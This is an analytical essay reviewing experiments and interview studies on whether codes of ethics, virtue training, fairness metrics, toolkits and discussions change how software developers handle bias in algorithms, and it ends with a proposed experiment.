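The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code influences developers' decisions. The researchers recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the ACM code was the backbone, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

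Each participant then read 11 short dilemmas and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Most of the dilemmas came from questions programmers had posted on an online forum. In one, the developer can download company data to a personal drive and work at home, or stay late at the office.

After correction for the number of dilemmas, the code had no statistically significant effect on students' or professionals' responses to any of them. Excluding the students who had barely looked at the material did not change this result.

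This result is limited evidence that a code of ethics has no effect. The largest gap among professionals was in a dilemma about intellectual property, where 71 per cent of those who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50 per cent of the others. With groups of about 50, an experiment needs a gap of about 27 percentage points to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and the correction makes the required gap larger. The experiment would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed one decision in ten. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal and had no group that received neither. None of the dilemmas was about bias between demographic groups.

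A more suggestive side finding came from a dilemma resembling the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only when they detected an inspection. Twelve of the 63 students and 42 of the 105 professionals said they would write software to evade a test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards were among those 12, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = .013). Perhaps remembering a real case with victims influences developers more than reading a principle. But students were not randomly assigned to remember the scandal, and those who follow such news may have cared more about ethics to begin with.

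Hagendorff cites this result to argue for virtue, but the researchers did not measure or train anyone's character. A course on honesty and courage might have left those 11 answers unchanged.

### Biased data and biased programmers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 people to each write an algorithm that predicts mathematics performance from the biographical details on a job application. Most were students on a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, and 60 were freelancers. The researchers ran every algorithm on 20,000 people whose test scores they already knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions. They also tested the algorithms on pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, as in an audit study.

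The engineers worked under one of four conditions, which the researchers assigned at random.

| Group | Training data | Help with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrepresentative | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Unrepresentative | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and guidance | Unrepresentative | The reminder and a short, plain paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples |

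Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) filed their plan, *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Training Data?*, in a public trial registry. Its unrepresentative sample consists of people who fit the stereotype about who is good at mathematics. An algorithm trained on this sample will tend to learn a larger difference between men and women than really exists.

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions, but about a third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers' effort. Engineers with representative data spent more hours on their algorithms and responded more strongly to rewards, presumably because an extra hour achieved more. An employer who wants careful developers might therefore start by giving them representative data.

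The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance (how widely predictions scatter) rather than bias (how far they are off in one direction on average). Suppose a woman's true score is 260 and four engineers' algorithms predict 230, 240, 250 and 260, which is 15 points too low on average. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful, the predictions might become 240, 245, 245 and 250. The mean squared error falls from 350 to 237.5, but the algorithms are just as unfair to women as before because the average prediction is still 15 points too low.

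A paper giving technical guidance reduced bias among the engineers who understood it. Most did not understand it, and the algorithms from the whole group given the paper were worse overall than those from engineers who received only the reminder. Those who understood the paper may have been better programmers from the start, since the researchers could randomise who received it but not who understood it.

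The engineers also took a test of implicit bias, which measures how readily a person associates men or women with careers. The researchers found no evidence that engineers with low scores, women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. But two men's algorithms tended to make more similar errors than a man's and a woman's, so averaging the predictions of a man's and a woman's algorithms gave better results. This supports having mixed teams even if no member is fairer than another.

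The result counts against the view that unprejudiced people will build unbiased systems, but it is weaker evidence about the virtue of justice. A low score on an association test is very different from a disposition to treat people fairly, and the experiment left little room for good motives to make a difference. The engineers earned grades or bonuses for accurate predictions about a representative population, so even a selfish engineer had a reason to correct the data. Real employers often reward accuracy on the same skewed records that caused the problem. The true scores were also known, so nobody had to choose between conflicting fairness metrics.

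The sample has fewer working professionals than the researchers planned, which was to include 200 hired developers. Their four-page summary gives the direction of most effects but not their size, so readers cannot compare the reminder with interventions in other experiments.

Moral arguments can also lead people to worse decisions. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly assigned business decision-makers to read different arguments from activism about AI fairness. Those who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable tended to abandon AI for human review, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities. Arguments that compared the AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. The first group may have been sincere about fairness, but they needed to compare outcomes to act on it sensibly.

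### A sense of responsibility

Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, come closer to testing a moral attitude. They paid 263 US-based programmers to complete a five-minute online survey and randomly assigned each one of two texts about the views of "leading experts". In the low-responsibility text, the experts say that a programmer's job is technical, that specialised teams, companies and governments should deal with bias, and that autonomous systems will eventually be responsible for their own actions. In the high-responsibility text, they say that the job is both technical and ethical, and that programmers share the duty to combat bias.

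The programmers then rated nine statements from 1 to 7, such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups." They also rated four statements about whether society should try to make groups equal. The researchers split the programmers at the median into those more and less opposed to such efforts. The table gives the average intention to correct bias. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers.

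| Programmers | Low-responsibility text | High-responsibility text | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.72 | 5.36 | 0.39 |
| More opposed to group equality | 3.71 | 5.02 | 0.79 |
| Less opposed to group equality | 5.61 | 5.70 | 0.05 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that a random reader of the high-responsibility text would have a stronger intention than a random reader of the other text about 61 per cent of the time. The figure is about 71 per cent among readers more opposed to equality and 51 per cent, close to chance, among the rest.

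So the text mattered only to people who were not already inclined to correct bias. The two groups differed by 1.9 points under the low-responsibility text and by about 0.7 under the high-responsibility text. Telling programmers that fairness is part of their job may therefore influence reluctant staff more than willing ones. The figures also suggest that attitudes matter when nobody asks developers to take responsibility, which is roughly what defenders of virtue would predict.

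The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the high-responsibility text strengthened people's intentions or the other text made them feel free to stop caring. The programmers also rated their attitudes to equality after reading the text, so it could have influenced those ratings. The researchers asked what the programmers intended to do just after they had read what experts expect of a programmer, so some may have given the answer that seemed to be wanted. Román Almánzar and colleagues call their measure "moral imagination", but agreeing with nine statements is much easier than imagining how a particular model could harm someone.

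### Warnings, toolkits and stories

Newer experiments show developers metrics while they work. For *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) wrote a tool that monitors a data scientist's code and displays a notice when, say, the data include race or one group has more missing values. They asked 51 data scientists to build a model that approves or denies loans. Some saw the notices throughout, some only at the end and some never.

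People who saw the notices throughout were far less likely to use race and other protected characteristics as predictors. They more often filled in missing values instead of deleting the record, and as a group they produced models with smaller differences in performance between racial groups. People without notices did not calculate the same information themselves. They were also more comfortable with the idea of deploying their models, although they knew less about those models.

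One of these improvements, dropping race as a predictor, is ambiguous because it may not close the gap between groups, as Amsterdam found with nationality. But the experiment shows that competent people overlooked problems until a tool measured them. Nothing suggests that the uninformed group cared less about fairness.

*Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing metrics with motivation directly, in a small experiment. Twelve data scientists, each with at least five years' experience, first built a model without help. On another day, they built a second model for a different task. One task concerned credit risk and the other income. Before the second model, the researchers gave six of them, chosen at random, a short story about bias, such as banks treating women unfairly. The other six received Aequitas,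 a toolkit that calculates and displays fairness metrics.

The researchers counted how many of 12 responsible practices each person followed, such as examining subgroups or auditing for bias. They also compared the share of the model's positive predictions that were wrong in the disadvantaged group with the share in the other group. A ratio of 1 between the two shares is predictive parity.

| | Story: first model | Story: second model | Toolkit: first model | Toolkit: second model |
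|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible practices (of 12) | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Ratio of error shares | 2.05 | 1.65 | 2.45 | 1.18 |
| Accuracy | 59% | 60% | 61% | 58% |

Both groups changed how they worked, but only the toolkit group's models became clearly fairer. The story group's improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Using the toolkit also took more mental effort. Neither group's models changed significantly in accuracy, but with six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss.

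Dong and colleagues conclude that motivation may not be enough without tools to act on it. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the toolkit, because auditing for bias counts as a responsible practice and Aequitas is an auditing tool. Everyone first worked without help, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. All three women in the study were in the story group, and they told the researchers that they identified with the women in the story. Reading a paragraph about unfair banks is also unlikely to have the same effect as years of developing good judgment.

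### Choosing what to build

Some unfairness enters before anyone trains a model, when a team decides which features to build. In *User Personas Improve Social Sustainability*, Ayoola, Kuutila and colleagues (2024) gave 79 computer science students a list of 27 possible features for a facial recognition system in a shopping mall. A third would benefit social justice, a third would harm it and a third were neutral. One harmful feature let a shop owner track where customers went after leaving the shop. The researchers randomly assigned the students to receive personas (profiles of fictional users), a map of everyone with a stake in the system, both or neither.

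Students with personas gave the harmful features significantly lower priority. The personas did not significantly raise the priority of the beneficial features, and the map had no significant effect on either kind. The researchers had calculated that they needed 104 students to detect a medium-sized effect, so the null results are tentative. A persona and a map can contain much the same information about who is affected, but perhaps people take more notice of a person with a name and a life than of a box on a diagram. The personas seem to have helped ordinary students with part of what Hagendorff calls care.

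Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, used a similar exercise with 27 pairs of students and a loan system. Pairs with at least one LGBTQIA+ member made an average of 6.92 fair decisions out of 16, compared with 6.50 for the others. These pairs rejected more of the eight unfair features (5.23 against 4.29) but gave top priority to fewer of the eight fair ones (1.69 against 2.21). The title overstates the evidence, because the researchers chose this way of dividing the pairs after the exercise, once they saw how many students had reported each characteristic, and did not test whether chance could explain the differences. Cowgill and colleagues, who had many more participants and examined finished algorithms, found no such advantage for women or minorities.

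### Choices, models and intentions

The finished model is the best of these measures for the people it will judge, because a developer's intentions help an applicant only if they change the result. Stated choices and intentions are easier to collect, but people may not act on them. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) makes the same point about computer science students, so it compares their ethical beliefs with what they do when looking for jobs. McNamara and colleagues would also have preferred to study real decisions, but the software researchers they interviewed in a pilot were reluctant to discuss their own.

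None of the three main experiments measured virtue in the full sense of a stable disposition. A dilemma with two printed options tests judgment after someone else has noticed the problem. An algorithm shows what an engineer did, but she may have removed a bias out of concern for women or to get a better grade. A survey taken once, in five minutes, can't show that an attitude is stable. To conclude that a developer is just, researchers would have to see her act fairly in several situations, including some where doing so went against her own interests, and have some evidence of her reasons.

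Many of the participants were also students. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) reports that a workshop for software architects reduced optimism and anchoring, the tendency to cling to a first idea, and that practitioners responded more strongly than students. This suggests that experience makes developers easier to influence, at least with this kind of training. The workshop's results are also some evidence that people can learn part of what Hagendorff calls prudence, although the workshop dealt with errors in design decisions, not unfairness between groups.

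### When AI writes the code

People wrote the models in these experiments, and Dong and colleagues switched off the AI features in their participants' software. AI now writes much production code, so a developer's influence increasingly comes from what she asks for, checks and accepts.

Some of the findings may therefore no longer hold. Most of Cowgill's engineers did not follow the advice on correcting a sample, but an AI assistant can now apply such a method in minutes. Someone still has to suspect the sample, because the assistant may not raise the problem unprompted. People reviewing code may also miss errors that produce the results they expect. Ferman and Finamor (2025) set a recruitment test for research jobs in which candidates could make a simple coding error, and randomised whether the error would lead to an expected or a surprising result. Candidates were 20 per cent more likely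 to detect the error when the result was surprising. A reviewer who expects foreigners to make more mistakes on welfare forms might likewise accept a faulty model that appears to confirm this.

Programming with AI may also weaken developers' sense of responsibility. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 59 first-year students, found that those who programmed with AI performed better but retained less and felt less ownership. If professionals react the same way, more of them may come to agree with the text in which experts excuse programmers from dealing with bias.

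### A direct test of metrics and dispositions

No experiment has yet compared explicit metrics with developers' dispositions on equal terms. Researchers can't assign virtue at random, but they can measure developers' dispositions beforehand and then randomly choose which developers take part in a serious attempt to cultivate them.

Suppose researchers recruit working developers from several companies. Over some months, they observe each developer in small tasks unrelated to fairness metrics, recording, for instance, whether she reports an overpayment in her own favour or reads a complaint she could ignore. If people who do well in one task tend to do well in others months apart, there is a fairly stable trait to study. If they don't, the result supports the situationists' view and casts doubt on the virtue approach before the main experiment begins.

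The researchers then randomly assign half the developers to a six-month programme based on Hagendorff's advice, with discussions of real cases, time for reflection and managers who set an example. The other half spend the same time on technical training. Within each half, the researchers randomly choose some developers to receive a fairness target and a toolkit, and tell the rest only that the system should be fair. Everyone builds the same welfare-screening model, using AI assistants as they would at work. The researchers log whether the developer or the assistant proposes each check, and run the assistant alone for comparison.

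The data contain problems that the researchers have planted.

| Planted problem | What a target for citizens and non-citizens reveals | What else could lead to its discovery |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly flags non-citizens twice as often | The whole gap | A suspicion that leads someone to count |
| Slow records make recently separated applicants look dishonest | Nothing | Reading the files of people wrongly flagged |
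| The easiest way to meet the target is to flag more innocent citizens | Success | Remembering what the target is for |

Judges are not told which group each developer was in. They count the needless investigations and missed errors among new applicants whose true circumstances are known. Half the developers in each group expect an audit and half do not, because a good disposition should matter most when nobody is likely to check.

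If the target removes the first problem but only people with strong dispositions find the others, then the target and strong dispositions each address problems that the other can't. If the toolkit group does better on all three problems, whatever its members' dispositions, then measurement may be prompting people to look further, and a company could worry less about character. The programme might also change developers' survey answers but not their models, in which case the effect that Román Almánzar and colleagues found may be limited to intentions.

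The experiment would need about 200 developers to assess the target or the programme separately, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.39, the figure from the responsibility study. It would need more than 800 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size in how useful the target is with and without the programme. Running the experiment inside companies is feasible, at least on a smaller scale. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), developers at a company completed a questionnaire and training before the researchers randomly assigned them to do a standard task with or without AI.

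The result would depend largely on which problems were planted. A defender of metrics would choose gaps between large, well-recorded groups, and a defender of virtue would choose problems that nobody has thought to count. The two sides should therefore agree on the mixture in advance, ideally by sampling from failures in real systems. They would also have to agree on how many needless investigations to accept to avoid missing one error, which is a moral question that they can't settle by experiment.

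## Interviews and case studies of developers at work

Researchers who run experiments on developers usually invent the task, so the participants have no client to satisfy and no manager to overrule them. Interviewers can talk to developers who have both, but they depend on what those developers choose to say. Developers may want to appear principled, so an admission that a team never checks for unfairness is more believable than an assurance that it puts fairness first.

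### Teams without fairness metrics

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners for about 45 minutes each about projects in 23 countries. Their recruitment messages did not mention fairness, so they probably reached many people with no special interest in it. Most of the interviewees had worked with AI for five years or less.

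| Topic | Answers |
|---|---|
| How they check that a system is fair | 3 used explicit fairness metrics, 11 relied on general measures such as accuracy, 12 did little or no checking |
| Fairness against performance, usability and deadlines | 4 put fairness first, 6 treated it as negotiable, 16 left it out of the decision |
| Fairness against missing features | 5 put fairness first or gave it equal weight, 2 decided case by case, 16 put features first, 3 ignored fairness |

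Some people gave answers that fit more than one category.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for a fairness metric. One researcher said that a model for Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80 per cent. Suppose a model is tested on 900 people from a majority and 100 from a minority, and is right for 90 per cent of the majority but only 30 per cent of the minority. It would count as fair by this standard because its overall accuracy is 84 per cent.

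Some participants who did not use fairness metrics did not need them. Several worked on systems such as wireless communication and remote sensing, which may not sort people at all. One participant's example of a fairness requirement was that a model should predict traffic consistently on every type of road. The figure of 3 out of 26 therefore overstates the neglect of fairness metrics by an unknown amount.

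Other cases are harder to excuse. An engineer in Ecuador found that a model trained on American images often failed to recognise people with dark skin. Her company took the problem seriously enough to have a team create and label its own data. But she said the company didn't measure fairness, because its main concern was performance. Unless it compares error rates across groups, it can't know how much the new data helped.

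Knowing the metrics did not guarantee that they influenced decisions. A data science manager with nine years' experience used statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration by group, and had put fairness on the agenda of planning meetings. Yet he said that fairness would lose priority unless it was an explicit product requirement. A researcher with ten years' experience called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another developer saw no trade-off between fairness and features because his project had no fairness requirement. These accounts suggest that a metric influences decisions only when a client, an employer or a law requires it.

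A few people described acting on their own convictions. One consultant said that she extended deadlines when she couldn't guarantee fair data, though nobody checked how often she did this. A computer vision engineer delivered on time but told her supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained. Hagendorff would call this honesty, and it lets someone with more authority allow more time. But the information is easily lost. Ten participants said that fairness requirements were not officially documented, and some teams relied on conversations in meetings.

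Even these answers may overstate what practitioners know, because the interviewers explained fairness to participants who were unfamiliar with it and gave them examples of discrimination. One participant said at first that he had never heard of fairness in this context. His answers became much better informed after the explanation, possibly because he was repeating what he had just learned.

### Where developers turn for help

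In 2022 other researchers interviewed 40 AI developers from around the world for a study of practical wisdom published in 2024. They recruited on LinkedIn and told people the subject was ethics, so their volunteers were probably more interested in ethics than most developers. They guaranteed anonymity and agreed with each participant not to discuss particular companies or projects. This made it safer to speak openly but also means nobody can check the stories.

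Of the 37 developers who answered the question, 27 had been unsure at some point in the previous five years about the ethical way to handle a dataset or model. The researchers asked the developers where they had gone for help, or where they would go if they faced such a problem.

| Source of help | Developers |
|---|---|
| Colleagues or team members | 15 |
| Managers | 11 |
| Nowhere to go | 9 |
| Friends and family | 5 |
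| Internal or external experts | 4 |
| The community affected by the system | 1 |
| A code of ethics | 0 |

The last row is consistent with the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, in which a code of ethics made no detectable difference to developers' choices. Relying on colleagues works well if they are wise, but most of them will have had the same training. Eleven of the 40 had received no ethics training, and many of the others had covered only topics such as privacy, data security and research integrity. Everyone who answered the question thought developers should have some ethics training, but they preferred to discuss ethical problems during their daily work, ideally with experts, rather than in separate courses. Hagendorff gives organisations similar advice.

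One developer's difficulty came directly from fairness metrics. Companies had been advised not to collect data on race unless a product needed it, but were later encouraged to make sure their products worked equally well for people of every race. To check this, the developer would have had to infer people's race from other information, which raises its own ethical problems. The developer could at least consult policy experts within the company.

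Four of the 40 knew what they ought to do but could not do it. Three left the team or the company. Leaving may take fortitude, but the project then loses the person most likely to object again. The fourth stayed, partly because the team had handled other ethical issues well.

The researchers conclude that developers want to act ethically but lack the skill. Their interviews are better evidence of the lack of skill than of the desire to act ethically, since people who volunteer to talk about ethics are likely to care about it.

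### Pressure from employers

The 40 developers also described the obstacles they faced, although the interviewers had not asked about them. They mentioned the race to release products, incentives that rewarded profit and reputation, and the effort of getting software to work at all, which left little attention for anything else.

*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation posted online in June 2026, reports similar complaints from people who develop, manage or advise on AI systems. The interviews lasted 45 to 75 minutes. Malone-Gawu gives the number of participants as nine in the abstract, ten in a table and eleven in the findings, so the dissertation can't show how common any view was. Some participants also recruited others, which tends to produce a sample with similar opinions.

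One consultant told Malone-Gawu that companies have an incentive to move fast and that ethical review comes second to delivery dates. A data scientist said of bias, "You can point it out, but must still deliver the product." A lead developer said fairness "depends on what your company values". These people had noticed the problem and cared about it, but they had no power to delay a release. One participant, however, described a team that had built ethics checks into its ordinary development process, which suggests that the conflict between speed and fairness depends partly on how a company organises its work.

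Blaming an employer also lets developers excuse themselves. Hagendorff lists self-serving bias among the failings, and a developer who overlooked a disparity may prefer to remember a tight deadline. An AI architect in Malone-Gawu's study gave a less flattering explanation, that developers trust their models because they built them, which makes flaws harder to see. The complaint about deadlines is still credible. It also came up often in interviews by Boufaied and colleagues, who had not advertised for people concerned about fairness, and some of their participants said they put deadlines first without blaming anyone else.

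### Accountability as a virtue or a mechanism

Developers who accept responsibility for a system may still disagree about what that involves. For *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism*, Schmidt, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 AI developers about accountability, the obligation to justify their systems and answer for the results. Developers who judged actions by their consequences typically saw accountability as a mechanism for quality assurance, and it mainly affected how they carried out projects. Those who thought in terms of duties tended to see it as a virtue that they and their systems had to live up to.

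Suppose a company asks two developers to report error rates for each group. One complies because the report may reveal a defect before release, the other because she believes she owes an explanation to the people the system will be used to judge. Their reports could be identical, but the developers might act differently if the company stopped asking for them. The second would still have her reason to report, while the first would continue only if she still thought the reports were useful.

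The connection between duty and virtue is surprising because philosophers usually contrast duty ethics with virtue ethics. These developers seem to have been describing a personal obligation rather than a trained capacity to notice and judge well. Their answers are therefore better evidence that some developers feel personally accountable than that they have virtues in Aristotle's sense.

In *Algorithmic Accountability*, a 2025 dissertation that includes this study, Schmidt adds that developers' ethical outlook influenced whether they built accountability into their decisions on their own initiative or only reacted to compliance demands. But with 17 interviews, it is hard to tell whether the outlook or the behavior came first. Years of preparing for audits may have led a developer to see accountability as a mechanism. The interviews also can't show whether either group built fairer systems.

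Three other studies in the dissertation are relevant to how companies assign responsibility. In one, Schmidt put arguments about accountability into the tools that developers use. Developers readily felt accountable for following a proper process, but they needed more targeted prompts to feel equally accountable for what the system did. An engineer might therefore feel she has done her duty once she runs the required fairness test, whatever happens to the people the system flags. In a scenario-based survey, developers who felt more accountable preferred more cautious designs, with less autonomy and more transparent reasoning. In another survey, developers were less satisfied with their jobs and less sure of their roles when their sense of accountability differed from what others expected of them.

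### A Socratic dialogue at a Dutch bank

Most of the 40 developers wanted to work through ethical problems with other people, and a bank in the Netherlands gave seven of its staff a chance to do so. *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI* (Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe, 2025) describes the session, which lasted about two and a half hours. The participants were four data scientists, two legal specialists and an expert in compliance and ethics. All were volunteers who had worked on or with the AI systems that monitor customers' transactions for signs of fraud and terrorism. A professional facilitator from outside the bank led the discussion.

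In a Socratic dialogue of this kind, a group works through five phases to examine one member's real experience. Participants don't have to agree, because disagreement is meant to help them learn.

They first chose a question that neither facts nor law could answer: "To what extent do we want a machine to track down crime?" The word "want" discouraged them from discussing only what the technology could do or what the law allowed.

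In the second phase, each person described a real situation in which they had not known what to do or think, and the group voted for one to discuss. They chose the story of a legal specialist who had previously worked in the general banking department. A customer phoned because the bank had frozen her account after its system flagged her transactions. She had an Arabic surname and had donated to an Islamic foundation. The procedure required the employee to enter certain codes, tell the customer that the freeze was related to terrorism and transfer the call to another department. The customer's explanation sounded plausible, so the employee consulted a manager, but the instruction stayed the same. The employee later learned that the customer had done nothing wrong.

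The others asked about the facts and then about the employee's doubts and feelings. The facilitator interrupted anyone who started to give advice or defend automation. They identified the worst moment as when the employee had to treat the customer as a terrorism case despite sensing that she posed no threat.

In the third phase, participants imagined themselves in the employee's place and said what they would have felt, thought and done. One data scientist would have sympathised with the customer but accepted that the bank had to investigate, and so would not have felt as bad as the employee did. Another would have lost confidence in the system and wanted to protect the customer. Hearing about this one customer also led the second data scientist to ask how often something was really wrong in such cases, which is the positive predictive value of a flag.

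In the fourth phase, they considered what people in such situations should do. Wilders and colleagues later condensed their opinions into short maxims, several of which conflict.

| Towards consistent systems | Towards the individual |
|---|---|
| Keep empathy to a minimum, and allow it only when the machine is uncertain | Use empathy, because it gives a fuller understanding than a machine can |
| Machines judge more consistently and objectively than people | A human mistake is more acceptable than a machine's |
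| Large volumes of transactions require automation | A person under suspicion must have a chance to be heard |

The disagreement about empathy was narrower than the table suggests. A data scientist and a legal specialist both wanted people to handle doubtful cases, but they disagreed about whether to trust a machine to identify the clear ones. The data scientist wanted machines to decide only the clear cases. The legal specialist replied that a case can look clear because the machine has very little of the relevant information. The specialist would let a machine make an initial selection, but wanted someone who understood the whole process to decide whether to report a customer.

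In the last phase, the group looked for the principle underlying the discussion and settled on a duty to protect human dignity.

Concern for justice gave the participants reasons both for and against consistent procedures. They valued equal treatment and wanted to reduce human bias, but they also wanted the bank to listen to customers and consider their circumstances. A consistent procedure can protect a customer from an employee who distrusts Arabic surnames, but it can also prevent an employee from helping a customer they believe is innocent. The participants also worried that a consistent system could apply a bias in its data to everyone.

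Fairness metrics address part of this problem. The bank could compare its rate of wrongful account freezes for customers with Arabic surnames with its rate for other customers. If it found a large gap, it would have to explain it. This comparison would show how the system treats others like this customer, which her own hearing could not, but even equal rates would not give her a hearing. The maxims also do not specify how many innocent customers' accounts the bank may freeze to catch one criminal.

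### Whether the dialogue made anyone more virtuous

Wilders and colleagues conclude that the dialogue cultivated practical wisdom, strengthened fortitude and gave participants a better understanding of justice, care, honesty and responsibility. These are the virtues on Hagendorff's list, and the researchers read them into the discussion afterwards, as the participants had not named them. For example, they interpreted calls for explainable systems as honesty, though a bank lawyer might want explanations only to comply with the law. The virtues are so broad that almost any serious conversation about detecting crime would seem to display them.

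The study had no comparison group, so an ordinary meeting about the same customer might have worked just as well. The researchers did not measure anyone's judgment before the session or conduct after it, and they report no change to the bank's system or procedure. They relied on a note-taker because a recording might have made people less open, so other researchers can't check their interpretation against the full conversation. Wilders, the first author, discloses having belonged to a group that practises Socratic dialogue as a hobby, and acknowledges being influenced by this when judging the method.

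Wilders and colleagues present the case mainly as an illustration, and it is useful as one because it shows that data scientists and lawyers at one bank could state conflicting ideas of fairness clearly and question one another about them. They suggest that such discussions could help teams choose fairness metrics by making them explain what ought to matter and why. The researchers could test this by asking participants to choose a metric and a threshold before and after a dialogue, and comparing their choices and reasons with those of a group that held an ordinary meeting.

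They also recognise that junior staff may be afraid to speak, and propose leaving senior managers out of the early sessions. This could make the conversation more honest, but in the case of the frozen account, the employee did take doubts to a manager, who had the procedure followed anyway. To help the next customer, the bank would have to let whoever takes such a call pause the procedure or send the case to someone who can lift the freeze.
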